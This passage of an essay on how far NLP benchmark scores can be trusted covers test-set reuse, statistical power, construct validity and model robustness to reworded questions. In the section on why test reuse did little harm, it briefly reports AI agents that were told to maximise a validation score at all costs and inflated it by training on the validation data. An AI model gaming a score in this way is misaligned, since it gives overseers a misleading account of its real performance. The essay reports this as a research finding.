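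Models could nearly match their original scores on the rebuilt Wikipedia test and still fail on rewritten questions, because the rebuilt test probably contains the same annotation artifacts as the original. A model that relied on those artifacts could keep its score.

### Did later studies agree?

Researchers had already found the same pattern in image recognition. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how they rebuilt the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard collections of labelled pictures. Every model did worse on the new pictures, but models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) cautions that rebuilding a test set can itself introduce bias, so a drop in scores may not be entirely due to the models. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019),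 Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

In *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, Liu and Ritter (2022) rebuilt a language-processing test that researchers had reused for almost 20 years. The task is to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news stories. The old stories date from December 1996, and the new ones from the same days in December 2020. Across more than 20 models, each extra F1 point on the old test went with an average of 2.7 extra points on the new one, whereas overfitting would have made the gains on the new test smaller.

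That slope is weaker evidence against overfitting than it looks. Older models depended on older text and did very badly on 2020 news (one lost a fifth of its score), which steepens the line whether or not the newer models overfitted. Liu and Ritter's second check is more convincing. They reshuffled the 1996 data into new training and test sets. Overfitted models should have done worse on these, but most scores rose slightly. They attribute most of the drops on 2020 stories to the age of the text used in pretraining.

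In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) fine-tuned eight pretrained models on three GLUE datasets. They tried 30 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and repeated this 30 times on different splits of the data. They chose the best settings either on separate validation items, as is standard, or on the test items themselves. Choosing on the test items inflated the scores but barely changed the order of the models. On the paraphrase dataset, the average inflation was about as large as the ordinary variation between runs, and for four of the eight models it was slightly larger.

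Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers should feel free to tune on the test set as long as they report it. I would not go that far on this evidence, because the inflation from tuning on the test set, unlike random variation, does not average out over repeated runs. Thirty settings are also far fewer than a whole field tries over several years.

### Why reuse did so little harm, and when it might do more

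One explanation is that the competing models resemble each other. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) argue in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that models which give mostly the same answers amount to far fewer independent attempts than there are submissions. The example above assumed unrelated errors, so the real inflation would be less than one point.

Another explanation is that successful methods are simple to describe. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested this with AI agents that developed models for eight datasets, including the film reviews from GLUE. An agent tried up to several hundred versions and saw only a validation score for each. Its final scores held up on items it had never used. A second agent, given the training data and a summary of about 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), came within 5% of the first agent's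 result in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short cannot record the quirks of thousands of validation items.

The result changed when the researchers gave agents the validation items themselves and told them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on unseen items, often because the agents had trained on the validation data.

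In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) found a weakness in leaderboards that combine several tasks, as GLUE does. On a leaderboard with a single score, developers mostly learn something new when a model sets a record. If there are many tasks, a model can be the best under one weighting but not another, so far more submissions give useful feedback. They attacked copies of four language model leaderboards by submitting random rules for choosing which of two models answers each question, then combining the rules by vote.

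When the leaderboard revealed a submission's task scores unless an earlier submission had matched or beaten it on every task, the attack's final system came first on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When the leaderboard revealed only new records on the overall score, this happened in 49% of trials. The attacks took 2,048 submissions on one leaderboard and 32,768 on the others. A single developer would need 28 years to make 2,048 submissions at SuperGLUE's limit of six a month. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often this problem occurs in ordinary development.

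The SQuAD result also depends on conditions that no longer hold for most models. Stanford never published the test questions, and the models date from 2016 to 2019. Developers now pretrain on huge collections of web text, which can contain a benchmark's questions and answers. This contamination inflates the old score even if no developer tunes to it. Familiar passages may matter too, since BERT's pretraining text included Wikipedia and probably many of the passages in both the old and new Wikipedia tests. Familiarity can't fully explain the losses on tests outside Wikipedia, because BiDAF did not have this kind of pretraining and lost even more on Amazon.

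Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their study, since an agent that memorised validation items in pretraining could exploit them without the scores. They think memorisation is unlikely because the agents improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, but say that datasets collected after the agents' training ended would test for it more directly.

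## What does a score on held-out data allow one to conclude?

Miller and colleagues divided the difference between two SQuAD scores into gaps due to sampling, reuse of the test, and a change of source. These gaps also limit what anyone can conclude from a single score. Concluding that a model can read because it scored 90 on this test takes three inferences, and each needs its own evidence.

| Known | Conclusion | What the conclusion needs |
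|---|---|---|
| Score on these test items | Accuracy on all items from the same source | Items drawn at random from the source, which nobody used to train or choose the model |
| Accuracy on one source | Accuracy on other sources | Tests on those sources, or knowledge of how they differ |
| Accuracy on several sources | The model has the skill | Evidence that the right answers come from the skill and not from something else |

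A chart title such as Codesota's "The Road to Parity" makes all three inferences at once.

### From the test items to their source

Ordinary statistics covers the first of these inferences. Suppose that a model would correctly answer a share p of all the items a source could supply. If a researcher draws n items at random, the share that the model gets right varies around p with a standard error of

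√(p(1 − p)/n).

For about 95% of test sets drawn this way, the true accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. For a score of 90% on 10,000 items, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is therefore about 89.4% to 90.6%.

The calculation assumes that the items are independent. SQuAD's questions are not fully independent, because workers wrote up to five on each paragraph, and a model that misreads a paragraph may get several of them wrong. If a model always got all five right or all five wrong, 10,000 questions would give only as much information as 2,000, and the margin would grow to 1.3 points. The true margin is between that and the margin calculated for independent items.

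The interval supports no conclusion about text from other sources, because its formula uses only n, the number of items, and p, the accuracy on one source. A million items would shrink the margin to 0.06 points, but the interval would still describe accuracy on that source alone. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023), a paper on scores for machine-written text, makes the related point that a measure with low validity produces systematic errors that more items do not average out. BERT-Large's SQuAD score had a margin of roughly half a point, but its score on Amazon reviews was almost 12 points lower.

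### From one source to another

A made-up example shows how a precise score can mislead. Model A has learned a shortcut, such as the lexical overlap rule. It is right on 98% of the items where the shortcut works and on 5% of the contrary items, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Model B does not use the shortcut and is right on 92% of both kinds. If c is the share of contrary items in a test, B always scores 92, and A scores

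98(1 − c) + 5c = 98 − 93c.

| Share of contrary items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0 | 92.0 |
| 4% | 94.3 | 92.0 |
| 6.5% | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| 20% | 79.4 | 92.0 |
| 50% | 51.5 | 92.0 |

On a test of 10,000 items, 4% of them contrary, A leads B by 2.3 points, several times the margin of error. A developer would be right to conclude that A is better on this source, and a larger test would only strengthen that conclusion. But B is better on any source where more than about 6.5% of the items are contrary.

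A gets only about 20 of the test's 400 contrary items right, but this becomes visible only if someone suspects the shortcut and scores those items separately. HANS tests for three suspected rules in this way. Half of its items are contrary, so 51.5 is not A's accuracy on texts in general either. For a user whose own texts contained 2% contrary items, A would score 96.1 and remain the better choice. Users need to know the share of contrary items in the texts they will process, and neither test measures that.

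The two models change places because A relies completely on the shortcut and B does not rely on it at all. The SQuAD models were probably more alike, since their developers had trained them on the same questions, and their order mostly stayed the same when the source changed. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) also cites earlier studies for the view that methods which improve scores on several benchmarks tend to help on new tasks.

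This evidence fairly strongly supports using a benchmark to rank models within a domain and, with more caution, on similar text elsewhere. The SQuAD evidence is less helpful for choosing between two models near the top. It covers more than 100 models, from weak to strong, and a range that wide produces a high correlation between two tests even if neighbouring models often swap places. XLNet, for example, lost its first place on the New York Times test. So a model that leads by ten points on SQuAD very probably also reads news articles better, but a half-point lead is weak evidence of this. Whatever the size of the lead, the ranking doesn't show how often the model will be right on the new text.

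### From accuracy to the skill

Even high accuracy on several sources doesn't show how a model gets its answers. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. The term comes from psychological testing, where researchers also have to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same SQuAD score can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

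Salaudeen and colleagues therefore start from the claim being made. It may be about a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook, or about a construct, an abstract ability such as mathematical reasoning. If a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, it is reasonable to expect it to do well on the textbook too, and anyone can check. Concluding that the system reasons like a human expert takes a much larger leap. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a version of the argument for policymakers, adds that expert reasoning also requires common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems do not test.

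A claim needs more kinds of evidence the further it goes beyond the score. Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds, and the last column of the table below applies their questions to SQuAD as a test of reading.

| Kind of validity | Question | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the items cover the whole skill? | Only answers that are a span of words, only Wikipedia |
| Criterion | Does the score predict results on an accepted outside measure? | Nobody agreed on such a measure of reading |
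| Construct | Does the score reflect this ability and not another? | Doubtful, because models took wrong answers from sentences that shared words with the question |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Rankings mostly did, levels did not |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on the score? | Developers had no reward for models that could read other kinds of text |

Salaudeen and colleagues examine GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard even for people who can search the web. GPQA accuracy is reasonable evidence that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in these sciences, although the questions may leave out some subfields. To support a claim about scientific questions in general, GPQA scores would have to predict something else, such as results in real graduate examinations.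 To support a claim about reasoning, researchers would also have to show that the scores correlate with other measures of reasoning and don't just reflect knowledge or memorised answers. The paper that introduced GPQA offered neither kind of evidence, and Salaudeen and colleagues did not look for it elsewhere.

Psychologists have spent a century collecting such evidence about people. They know, for example, how results on an arithmetic test relate to working memory, and how working memory relates to other abilities. Cronbach and Meehl called a map of such relationships a nomological network. According to Salaudeen and colleagues, no one has built an explicit one for AI systems.

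A person who answers 90% of SQuAD's questions will usually also ignore a distracting sentence like those Jia and Liang added. Comparisons with human scores misled many readers partly because those readers expected the same of a model with a human-level score. Nobody had shown that the two abilities occur together in models.

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, argue that the problem starts before anyone writes a test item. They distinguish four levels: a broad idea such as "understanding", an explicit definition of it, the instrument that measures it, and the individual measurements. In their view, AI researchers tend to go directly from the broad idea to the instrument. Without a written definition, it is hard to say which items a test should include or whether a failure on one of them counts.

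### Can any benchmark measure a general ability?

Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can measure a general ability such as language understanding. They consider GLUE's collection of datasets arbitrary. GLUE's makers chose from other researchers' suggestions, largely on practical grounds such as licences, file formats and how much room models had to improve. They did not derive the list from a theory of what understanding requires, and it leaves out pragmatics, the study of what speakers mean beyond their literal words.

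Raji and colleagues also object that GLUE combines two abilities of very different scope. Knowledge of English grammar is fairly self-contained and a reader can apply it to any text, while knowledge of the world has no limit. A score that mixes them can look like evidence of a broader ability than either. They still recommend benchmarks for specific, well-defined tasks, and other methods, such as CheckList-style tests and error analysis, for broader questions.

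The worry about exaggerated claims was justified. Microsoft wrote in January 2021 that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE result was "an important milestone toward general AI". But the main difficulty in generalizing from a benchmark is the lack of a defined population to sample from, not the benchmark's finite size. A poll of 1,000 people can describe a whole country because pollsters know who belongs to the population and can draw a sample from it. No one has a list of everything that language understanding involves, so no one can tell whether nine datasets are a representative sample of it. The objection is much weaker for a narrower task, such as answering factual questions about Wikipedia articles.

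Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, take this narrower view, regarding a benchmark as an attempt to measure one well-defined task in one variety of language and one subject area. They concede that nobody can prove a benchmark measures its task faithfully, but they want the connection between benchmark and task to be as strong as possible because developers can only test models on concrete data.

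### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

Bowman and Dahl propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

1. A model that does well on it should be reliably good at the task in the same kind of text.
2. Its test items should have correct, unambiguous labels.
3. It should have enough statistical power to detect any difference between models that matters.
4. It should expose harmful social biases and not reward developers for building biased models.

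"What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?" (Bowman and Dahl, 2021) argued that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four of its criteria: validity, reliable annotation, statistical power, and disincentives for biased models. It called for better ordinary test sets rather than items selected because a current model fails on them.

Bowman and Dahl's first criterion is construct validity within a domain. At a minimum, the items should reflect the full range of language in the domain, test every behaviour the task requires, and contain so few annotation artifacts that only a model with the skill can score near human level. Bowman and Dahl know of no simple check for validity, but one sign would be that a clear gain on the benchmark brings a similar gain on any other reasonable test of the same task and domain. (A test built entirely from one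 model's mistakes would not be reasonable.) On SQuAD, gains carried over almost fully to new Wikipedia questions, but a distracting sentence added to the old passages could still mislead the models.

Labels can fail the second criterion because annotators are careless, instructions are unclear, or readers really disagree, as on the burrito question. Bowman and Dahl report that 36% of the short answers that people marked in Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries, differ significantly from the majority answer. Better instructions and several labels per item fix the errors caused by carelessness and unclear instructions. When readers really disagree, dataset makers can drop the item or score models against the full distribution of answers.

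Bowman and Dahl illustrate the third criterion by comparing a rise in accuracy from 80% to 81% with one from 98% to 98.1%. Each rise removes one in twenty of a model's errors, but they say it takes about a hundred times as much data to detect the smaller one reliably.

The reason lies in how the error of a measured difference shrinks. Two models take the same test, and only the items that exactly one of them gets right help to separate them. Let d be the share of such items and Δ the true difference in accuracy. The measured difference has a standard error of about √(d/n). To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (at the usual 5% level), Δ must be about 2.8 standard errors, so the test needs about

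n = 2.8² × d/Δ²

items. If d is 3% in both cases, detecting a one-point difference takes about 2,350 items, and detecting a tenth of a point takes about 235,000. Making Δ ten times smaller makes n a hundred times larger.

Detecting a gain of 0.1 points takes a hundred times as many items as detecting a gain of 1 point only if the models disagree equally often in both cases. Models at 98% and 98.1% can disagree on at most 3.9% of the items, while models at 80% and 81% can disagree on up to 39%. If the two models' errors were unrelated, the first pair would disagree on about 3.8% of the items and the second on about 31%. The smaller gain would then take only about twelve times as many items, or some 300,000 instead of 25,000. Even on optimistic assumptions, Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million.

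Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, used the disagreement rates of strong models to estimate the smallest gain over the best model of May 2020 that each GLUE test set could reliably detect. They compared this with the average gain in papers that claimed a new record.

| GLUE dataset | Test items | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
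|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun puzzles | about 150 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| Paraphrases | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| Film reviews | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| Inference, many genres (MNLI) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Quora question pairs | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest test sets, the typical record-setting gain was too small to confirm statistically. Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the improvements in the papers they surveyed had adequate statistical power. When a small test gives a significant result, it tends to exaggerate the gain, because only gains overestimated by chance are large enough to reach significance.

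On SQuAD 2.0, the smallest detectable gain was 0.56 points. The first model to pass the human exact-match score did so by 0.3 points, so the result was a statistical tie. A model and a person probably also disagree on more items than two strong models do, which raises the threshold further.

Recent models' scores also vary between runs, because the same model can answer a question differently each time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example in which collecting more answers to each question reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2% to 7.5%. Extra runs reduce only this variation, not the error that comes from having few questions.

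The fourth criterion, bias, has less to do with what a score shows. Bowman and Dahl accept that a model can understand text well and still be prejudiced, so a high score on a biased test could be accurate. They include bias because developers share models widely and put them into products. Measuring bias is not enough if nobody publishes the results. SuperGLUE requires developers to run its gender-bias diagnostic, but a large majority of papers that reported SuperGLUE scores left it out.

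### Do newer benchmarks meet these standards?

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how benchmark makers support their claims. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, mostly from the later years, and selected 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. A team of 29 experts answered the same questions about each one.

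- 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of these definitions were contested.
- Less than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query.
- 12.3% took all their items from datasets that happened to be available.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.
- 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity.

The last figure is generous, because a paper could count if it argued only that its design captured users' intentions better. The numbers are also approximate, since agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies published without going through a conference. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the 16% means only that many papers lacked the analysis to support a strong claim, not that the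 other differences were noise.

Bean and colleagues use AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators, to show how a sample of items can distort a result. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's score doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers. They also assess GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, and find it generally valid for what it contains. However, models scored markedly lower on new problems of the same kind, probably because the original ones had appeared in their training data. Bean and colleagues are more doubtful about using GSM8K as a test of general logical reasoning, which makes the same stretch from a criterion to a construct.

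The problem persists in newer kinds of test. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI agents, finds that construct validity still gets little attention in practice. Yet regulators have begun to rely on benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act refers to benchmarks as one indicator of whether a model poses systemic risk, a classification that brings further obligations for its developer.

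### When a failure does not show that the skill is missing

Failures need to be interpreted as carefully as successes. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies a distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology between competence, which is what a system knows, and performance, which is what it does when asked to use that knowledge. For example, people who know how to conjugate "swim" sometimes say "swimmed".

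Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. To find out, psychologists showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or appeared to float. The infants looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised, which suggests that they expected unsupported objects to fall. Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees can't produce the sounds of English, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

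Firestone suggests three ways to make such comparisons fair to machines, with examples mainly from image recognition.

Researchers can give a program human limits. Tiny changes to a photo that fool a program are often invisible to people, perhaps only because human eyes are less precise. When researchers searched for changes that would fool programs fitted with a model of the human retina, their altered picture of a cat looked like a dog to people too.

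Researchers can also test people under the same limits as the machine. Some programs label a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, which is less absurd than it seems because they must choose from a fixed list of labels. People who chose from such a list agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

Researchers can also adapt the task to people and programs separately. People recognise an object in a small piece of a photo down to a certain size, then suddenly fail. Programs seemed to get worse only gradually when tested on pieces chosen through experiments on people, but a program tested on pieces selected for it showed the same sudden drop.

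In the CheckList tests, models that had learned only the labels "positive" and "negative" had no way to answer "neutral". *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* cites work showing that a task's additional demands can hide what a language model is able to do. A strict answer format is one such demand, and Bean and colleagues found strict formats in about a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed.

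Researchers could use the distinction to excuse any failure, so Firestone asks them to test the supposed obstacle or show that it doesn't apply. He describes a failure that remains after such checks. Nine image-recognition networks learned to judge whether two shapes touch, but stayed near chance when judging whether two shapes are the same. Blurred vision could not explain the difference between the two tasks, and the networks chose between the same two answers as people did.

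The altered language tests give mixed evidence. ESIM recovered quickly on the negation set, which suggests a superficial obstacle, unless the model only learned to ignore one fixed phrase. BiDAF's weakness looks deeper, because extra training hardly helped once the distracting sentence was in a different position.

Human scores have the same ambiguity. *H-ARC* (2024), a study of people solving abstract visual puzzles, warns that its averages show how a paid online worker typically does at a given rate of pay. A bonus for correct answers or more time pressure might change the averages, but it would not change whether any person can solve a given puzzle.

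Whether a failure shows missing competence matters most to someone who wants to predict what a model could do with different instructions or a little more training. A company that wants to use a model as it is mainly needs to know whether the model will fail. For example, a sentiment model that cannot answer "neutral" will misjudge neutral reviews, whatever it knows about them.

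## Did larger and instruction-tuned models become robust to rewriting?

Models released since 2021 handle most of the old rewriting tests better than BERT did, but few of the gaps have closed completely. The weakness has also changed, because people now use models differently. The BERT that failed on HANS was a classifier that researchers had fine-tuned on one flawed dataset. Since about 2022, developers have mostly offered general models, which they pretrain and then train to follow instructions on many kinds of task, often with people rating the answers. This second stage is called instruction tuning. Users describe their task in a prompt instead of training the model further.

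A prompted model has had less opportunity than BERT to learn the habits of MNLI's crowdworkers, so it is less likely to rely on them. But it may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when someone rewords it, reorders the answer options, changes the layout or adds an irrelevant sentence. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which trivial format changes moved accuracy by up to 76 points.

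### Old failures cited against new models

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argues that researchers often make current models look weaker than they are by citing the failures of older ones. Of the ten papers on pretrained models he examined from the analysis track of a 2021 conference, none studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT. Readers therefore compare the successes of the newest models with the failures of an earlier generation.

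His main example is Jia and Liang's test with distracting sentences, which only covered models older than BERT. Later papers still cited it as evidence about "current deep learning systems", although the error rate on the altered questions had fallen by about half by 2019. On SuperGLUE's pronoun puzzles, BERT did slightly worse than chance and DeBERTa scored 96%, so an analysis of BERT's failure would not have applied to DeBERTa.

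Bowman separately objects to test sets made only of items that a particular model got wrong. That model scores zero by construction, and similar models will also do badly, whatever their ability. One could even build such a set against a careful person, since careful readers disagree about some items. He concludes that absolute scores on these sets are meaningless as measures of ability.

Bowman also criticises how people use Bender and Koller's argument that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. He accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. But the argument doesn't predict how well a model will do on text-only tasks, and several papers cite it as if it did.

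Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He doesn't propose the same rule for successes, because developers are likely to repeat a success with the next model, while nobody tries to repeat a failure. He regards hype as an equally real problem, but worries that a company that sees its system working will stop listening to researchers who say the system understands nothing, including when they warn about its biases.

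When Bowman wrote, he knew of no results from the best 2021 models on Jia and Liang's questions, so his view that these models would fail differently was an extrapolation from the 2019 models.

### Fine-tuned models up to 13 billion parameters

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, tested newer models on many of the old problems. They reviewed 177 papers from 2020 to 2022 and collected 101 pairs, each matching a training dataset with either a challenge set or a test set from a different source. They fine-tuned 19 models on the training datasets, three times each. The models ranged from 60 million to 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. For comparison, the larger version of RoBERTa has 355 million.

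In 14 pairings, at least one model scored above 90% on the ordinary test and lost no more than three points on text from another source. Gupta and colleagues consider these problems largely solved and advise against further research on them. Sentiment classifiers also held up on their challenge sets. In reading comprehension, however, no model scored above 90 F1 on the ordinary test and kept that score elsewhere.

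Models trained on the Quora question pairs scored up to 93.1% on Quora's own test. On PAWS-QQP, a set of question pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning, the best of them scored 50.9%, about the same as guessing. Like BERT on HANS, these models apparently still treated shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

The HANS results are harder to interpret because the paper's figures conflict. It reports best accuracies of 98.9% on the lexical overlap items, 70.3% on the subsequence items and 71.2% on the constituent items, but also 98.9% on HANS overall. The three parts are equally large, so no model can have scored above 80.1% on the full set, the average of the three best results. The overall figure is probably a mistake, since the text lists HANS among the sets that still cause trouble. The subsequence and constituent rules therefore still misled models that scored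 about 92% on ordinary inference items.

Better training data may help more than size. Gupta and colleagues also trained T5, with 11 billion parameters, on WANLI, a newer inference dataset that they consider to be of higher quality. This model did not break on any part of HANS, but it scored only 78.3% on WANLI itself, so its accuracy had less room to drop. Models trained on the old data still fail in the old way. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), models fine-tuned for inference judged 94.7% of HANS hypotheses to be implied by the premise. Only half of them are, so accuracy can't have exceeded 55.3%. Adding a formal diagram of each sentence's meaning led the models to judge fewer hypotheses to be implied, but it didn't improve their accuracy.

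Gupta and colleagues also repeated the CheckList tests. All 19 models scored above 89% on the Quora dataset, but their accuracy on the 53 simple tests for that task was as low as 51%. No model scored above 95% on even half of the tests, and on seven tests none scored above 60%. Larger models generally did better, although on several tests accuracy fell by ten points from one model size to the next larger one. Two newer models with 13 billion parameters were no better than T5.

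Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model with 11 billion parameters, was tested on contrast sets with eight worked examples in the prompt. It was consistent far more often than the 2020 models on four datasets, including IMDb film reviews and Quoref, but its consistency was high only on IMDb. On BoolQ and DROP, its ordinary scores rose without a matching rise in consistency. Asking the model to explain its reasoning before answering did not improve consistency on any dataset.

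### How many attacks really succeed?

Some earlier results also exaggerated the models' weakness. Researchers usually count an automatic attack as successful if the altered text makes a model change a correct answer. Gupta and colleagues further require that the right answer stay the same and that a simple detector not flag the text as an attack. They used GPT-4 to judge the right answers, and they estimate that it was wrong 10–20% of the time.

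The attack TextFooler appeared to succeed against the largest version of GPT-2 on 94.9% of MNLI items. Under the stricter definition, it succeeded on 6%. That figure makes the model look more robust than it was, because the researchers had trained the detector on TextFooler's output. DeepWordBug, which changes letters, is a fairer test because the detector had not seen it in training. Its success rate on MNLI still fell by 51.5 points. For three of the five attack methods, about 40% of the altered MNLI items no longer had the same right answer. The researchers tested only 100 items per dataset, but the result fits what human checkers of Adversarial GLUE had found two years earlier.

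### ChatGPT against fine-tuned systems

In early 2023, Wang, Hu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and nine other models on 576 items from Adversarial GLUE, without giving them examples or further training (*On the Robustness of ChatGPT*). They report an "attack success rate", which is in effect an error rate, since random guessing scores 66.7 on items with three possible answers. ChatGPT made the fewest errors on all five datasets and averaged 70.1% correct, compared with 58.0% for the next best model, OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and 46.7% for random guessing.

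DeBERTa averaged only 44.4%, but this comparison is unfair to fine-tuned systems. The researchers used versions that other people had trained for natural language inference, and on film reviews DeBERTa did worse than guessing. When Wang, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa separately on each dataset in 2021, it scored 60.9 on the benchmark's full test set. ChatGPT's lead over a properly trained classifier was probably closer to nine points than to 26. ChatGPT had another advantage, because the automatic attacks were selected using BERT and RoBERTa, which are much more similar to DeBERTa than to ChatGPT.

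Adversarial NLI (ANLI) consists of inference items that people wrote in three rounds to mislead strong models of the time. On the third and hardest round, text-davinci-002, a 2022 model from the GPT-3 series, got 31.2% right, which is below the one-third expected from guessing. ChatGPT got 44.7%, and the best fine-tuned model in the study by Gupta and colleagues got 49.6%. At that time, general models had no clear advantage over fine-tuned ones on the hardest inference items.

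By 2026, at least one model did better on adversarial items than on ordinary ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave Grok 4.7, which reasons at length before answering, the first 400 items of each dataset. It scored 77.9% on the adversarial dataset, ANLI, averaged over the three rounds, and 71.8% on MNLI. No other model they tested did better on ANLI than on MNLI. The low MNLI score may reflect the dataset's labels more than Grok's ability, since Pavlick and Kwiatkowski's human raters also often disagreed with those labels.

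Even ANLI doesn't fully rule out cues. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns, Grok kept 38% of its above-chance performance on ANLI, nearly as much as on MNLI (43%). Some of this could come from the remaining words and some from cues, or the model may have seen the items in training, as they have been public since 2020.

### Does the wording of a prompt still matter?

The most cited study of how prompted models changed with size is *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023, on adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming nearby cities, answering science questions and reformatting information. They gave every model each item in 15 wordings that a person might naturally use, and sorted about 4.2 million answers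 into correct, wrong and avoidant (not really answering).

To measure how much the wording matters, they take two wordings of an item at random. If c means that the model is correct with one wording and c′ that it is correct with the other, then

s = ½ [P(c′ | c) + P(not c′ | not c)].

The value is ½ if every item has the same chance of success and only the wording determines whether the model gets it right, and 1 if the wording never matters. They rescale this so that ½ becomes 0 and 1 becomes 100. A model that always gets half the items right, always gets a quarter wrong, and gets the last quarter right with only half of the wordings would score 73.

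Larger models and instruction-tuned models were more stable when prompts were reworded. The researchers could separate the two effects because nine of the models exist both with and without instruction tuning. The original GPT-3, for example, could do some easy additions only with a carefully chosen prompt. The later GPT models were much steadier, but answers to some items at every level of difficulty still depended on the wording.

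The "less reliable" in the title refers to wrong answers that users could not easily predict or catch, not to sensitivity to rewording, which fell in larger models. Instruction-tuned models avoided far fewer questions than earlier models, but they gave plausible wrong answers to many of the questions they no longer avoided. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on items of medium and high difficulty. No LLaMA model got 60% right on even the easiest items, and in most tasks users could not count on a correct answer at any level of difficulty. People who checked the answers often accepted wrong ones.

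The study also excludes models that use tools or reason at length. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of failures by o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B, some after small changes to a prompt. These examples show that the problem still existed in late 2024, but they don't measure how common it was. All the models except LLaMA ran in their ordinary chat windows, where the same prompt can produce different answers.

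### Rewording questions in 2026

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, up to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, using a more controlled design. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword questions from four benchmarks and discarded versions that kept 80% or more of the words. They kept a remaining version only if GPT-4.1-mini judged that it asked for the same information and a classifier trained on MNLI found that it and the original implied each other. People checked about 1,250 pairs and judged 92–98% of them equivalent. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1.

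| Benchmark | Questions | Original wording, % correct | Average over all wordings, % correct | Most common verdict differs from the verdict on the original, % | At least one verdict differs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 1,129 | 38.3 | 37.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 511 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 989 | 94.0 | 89.7 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
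| MATH (harder mathematics) | 152 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 4.9 | 7.7 |

The averages fell by 0.9 to 4.3 points, and across all 13 models the largest change was 7.3. But the results on many individual questions changed. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 gained about as many correct answers as it lost, and for 30% of the questions at least one version of the question led to a different verdict (correct, wrong or not attempted).

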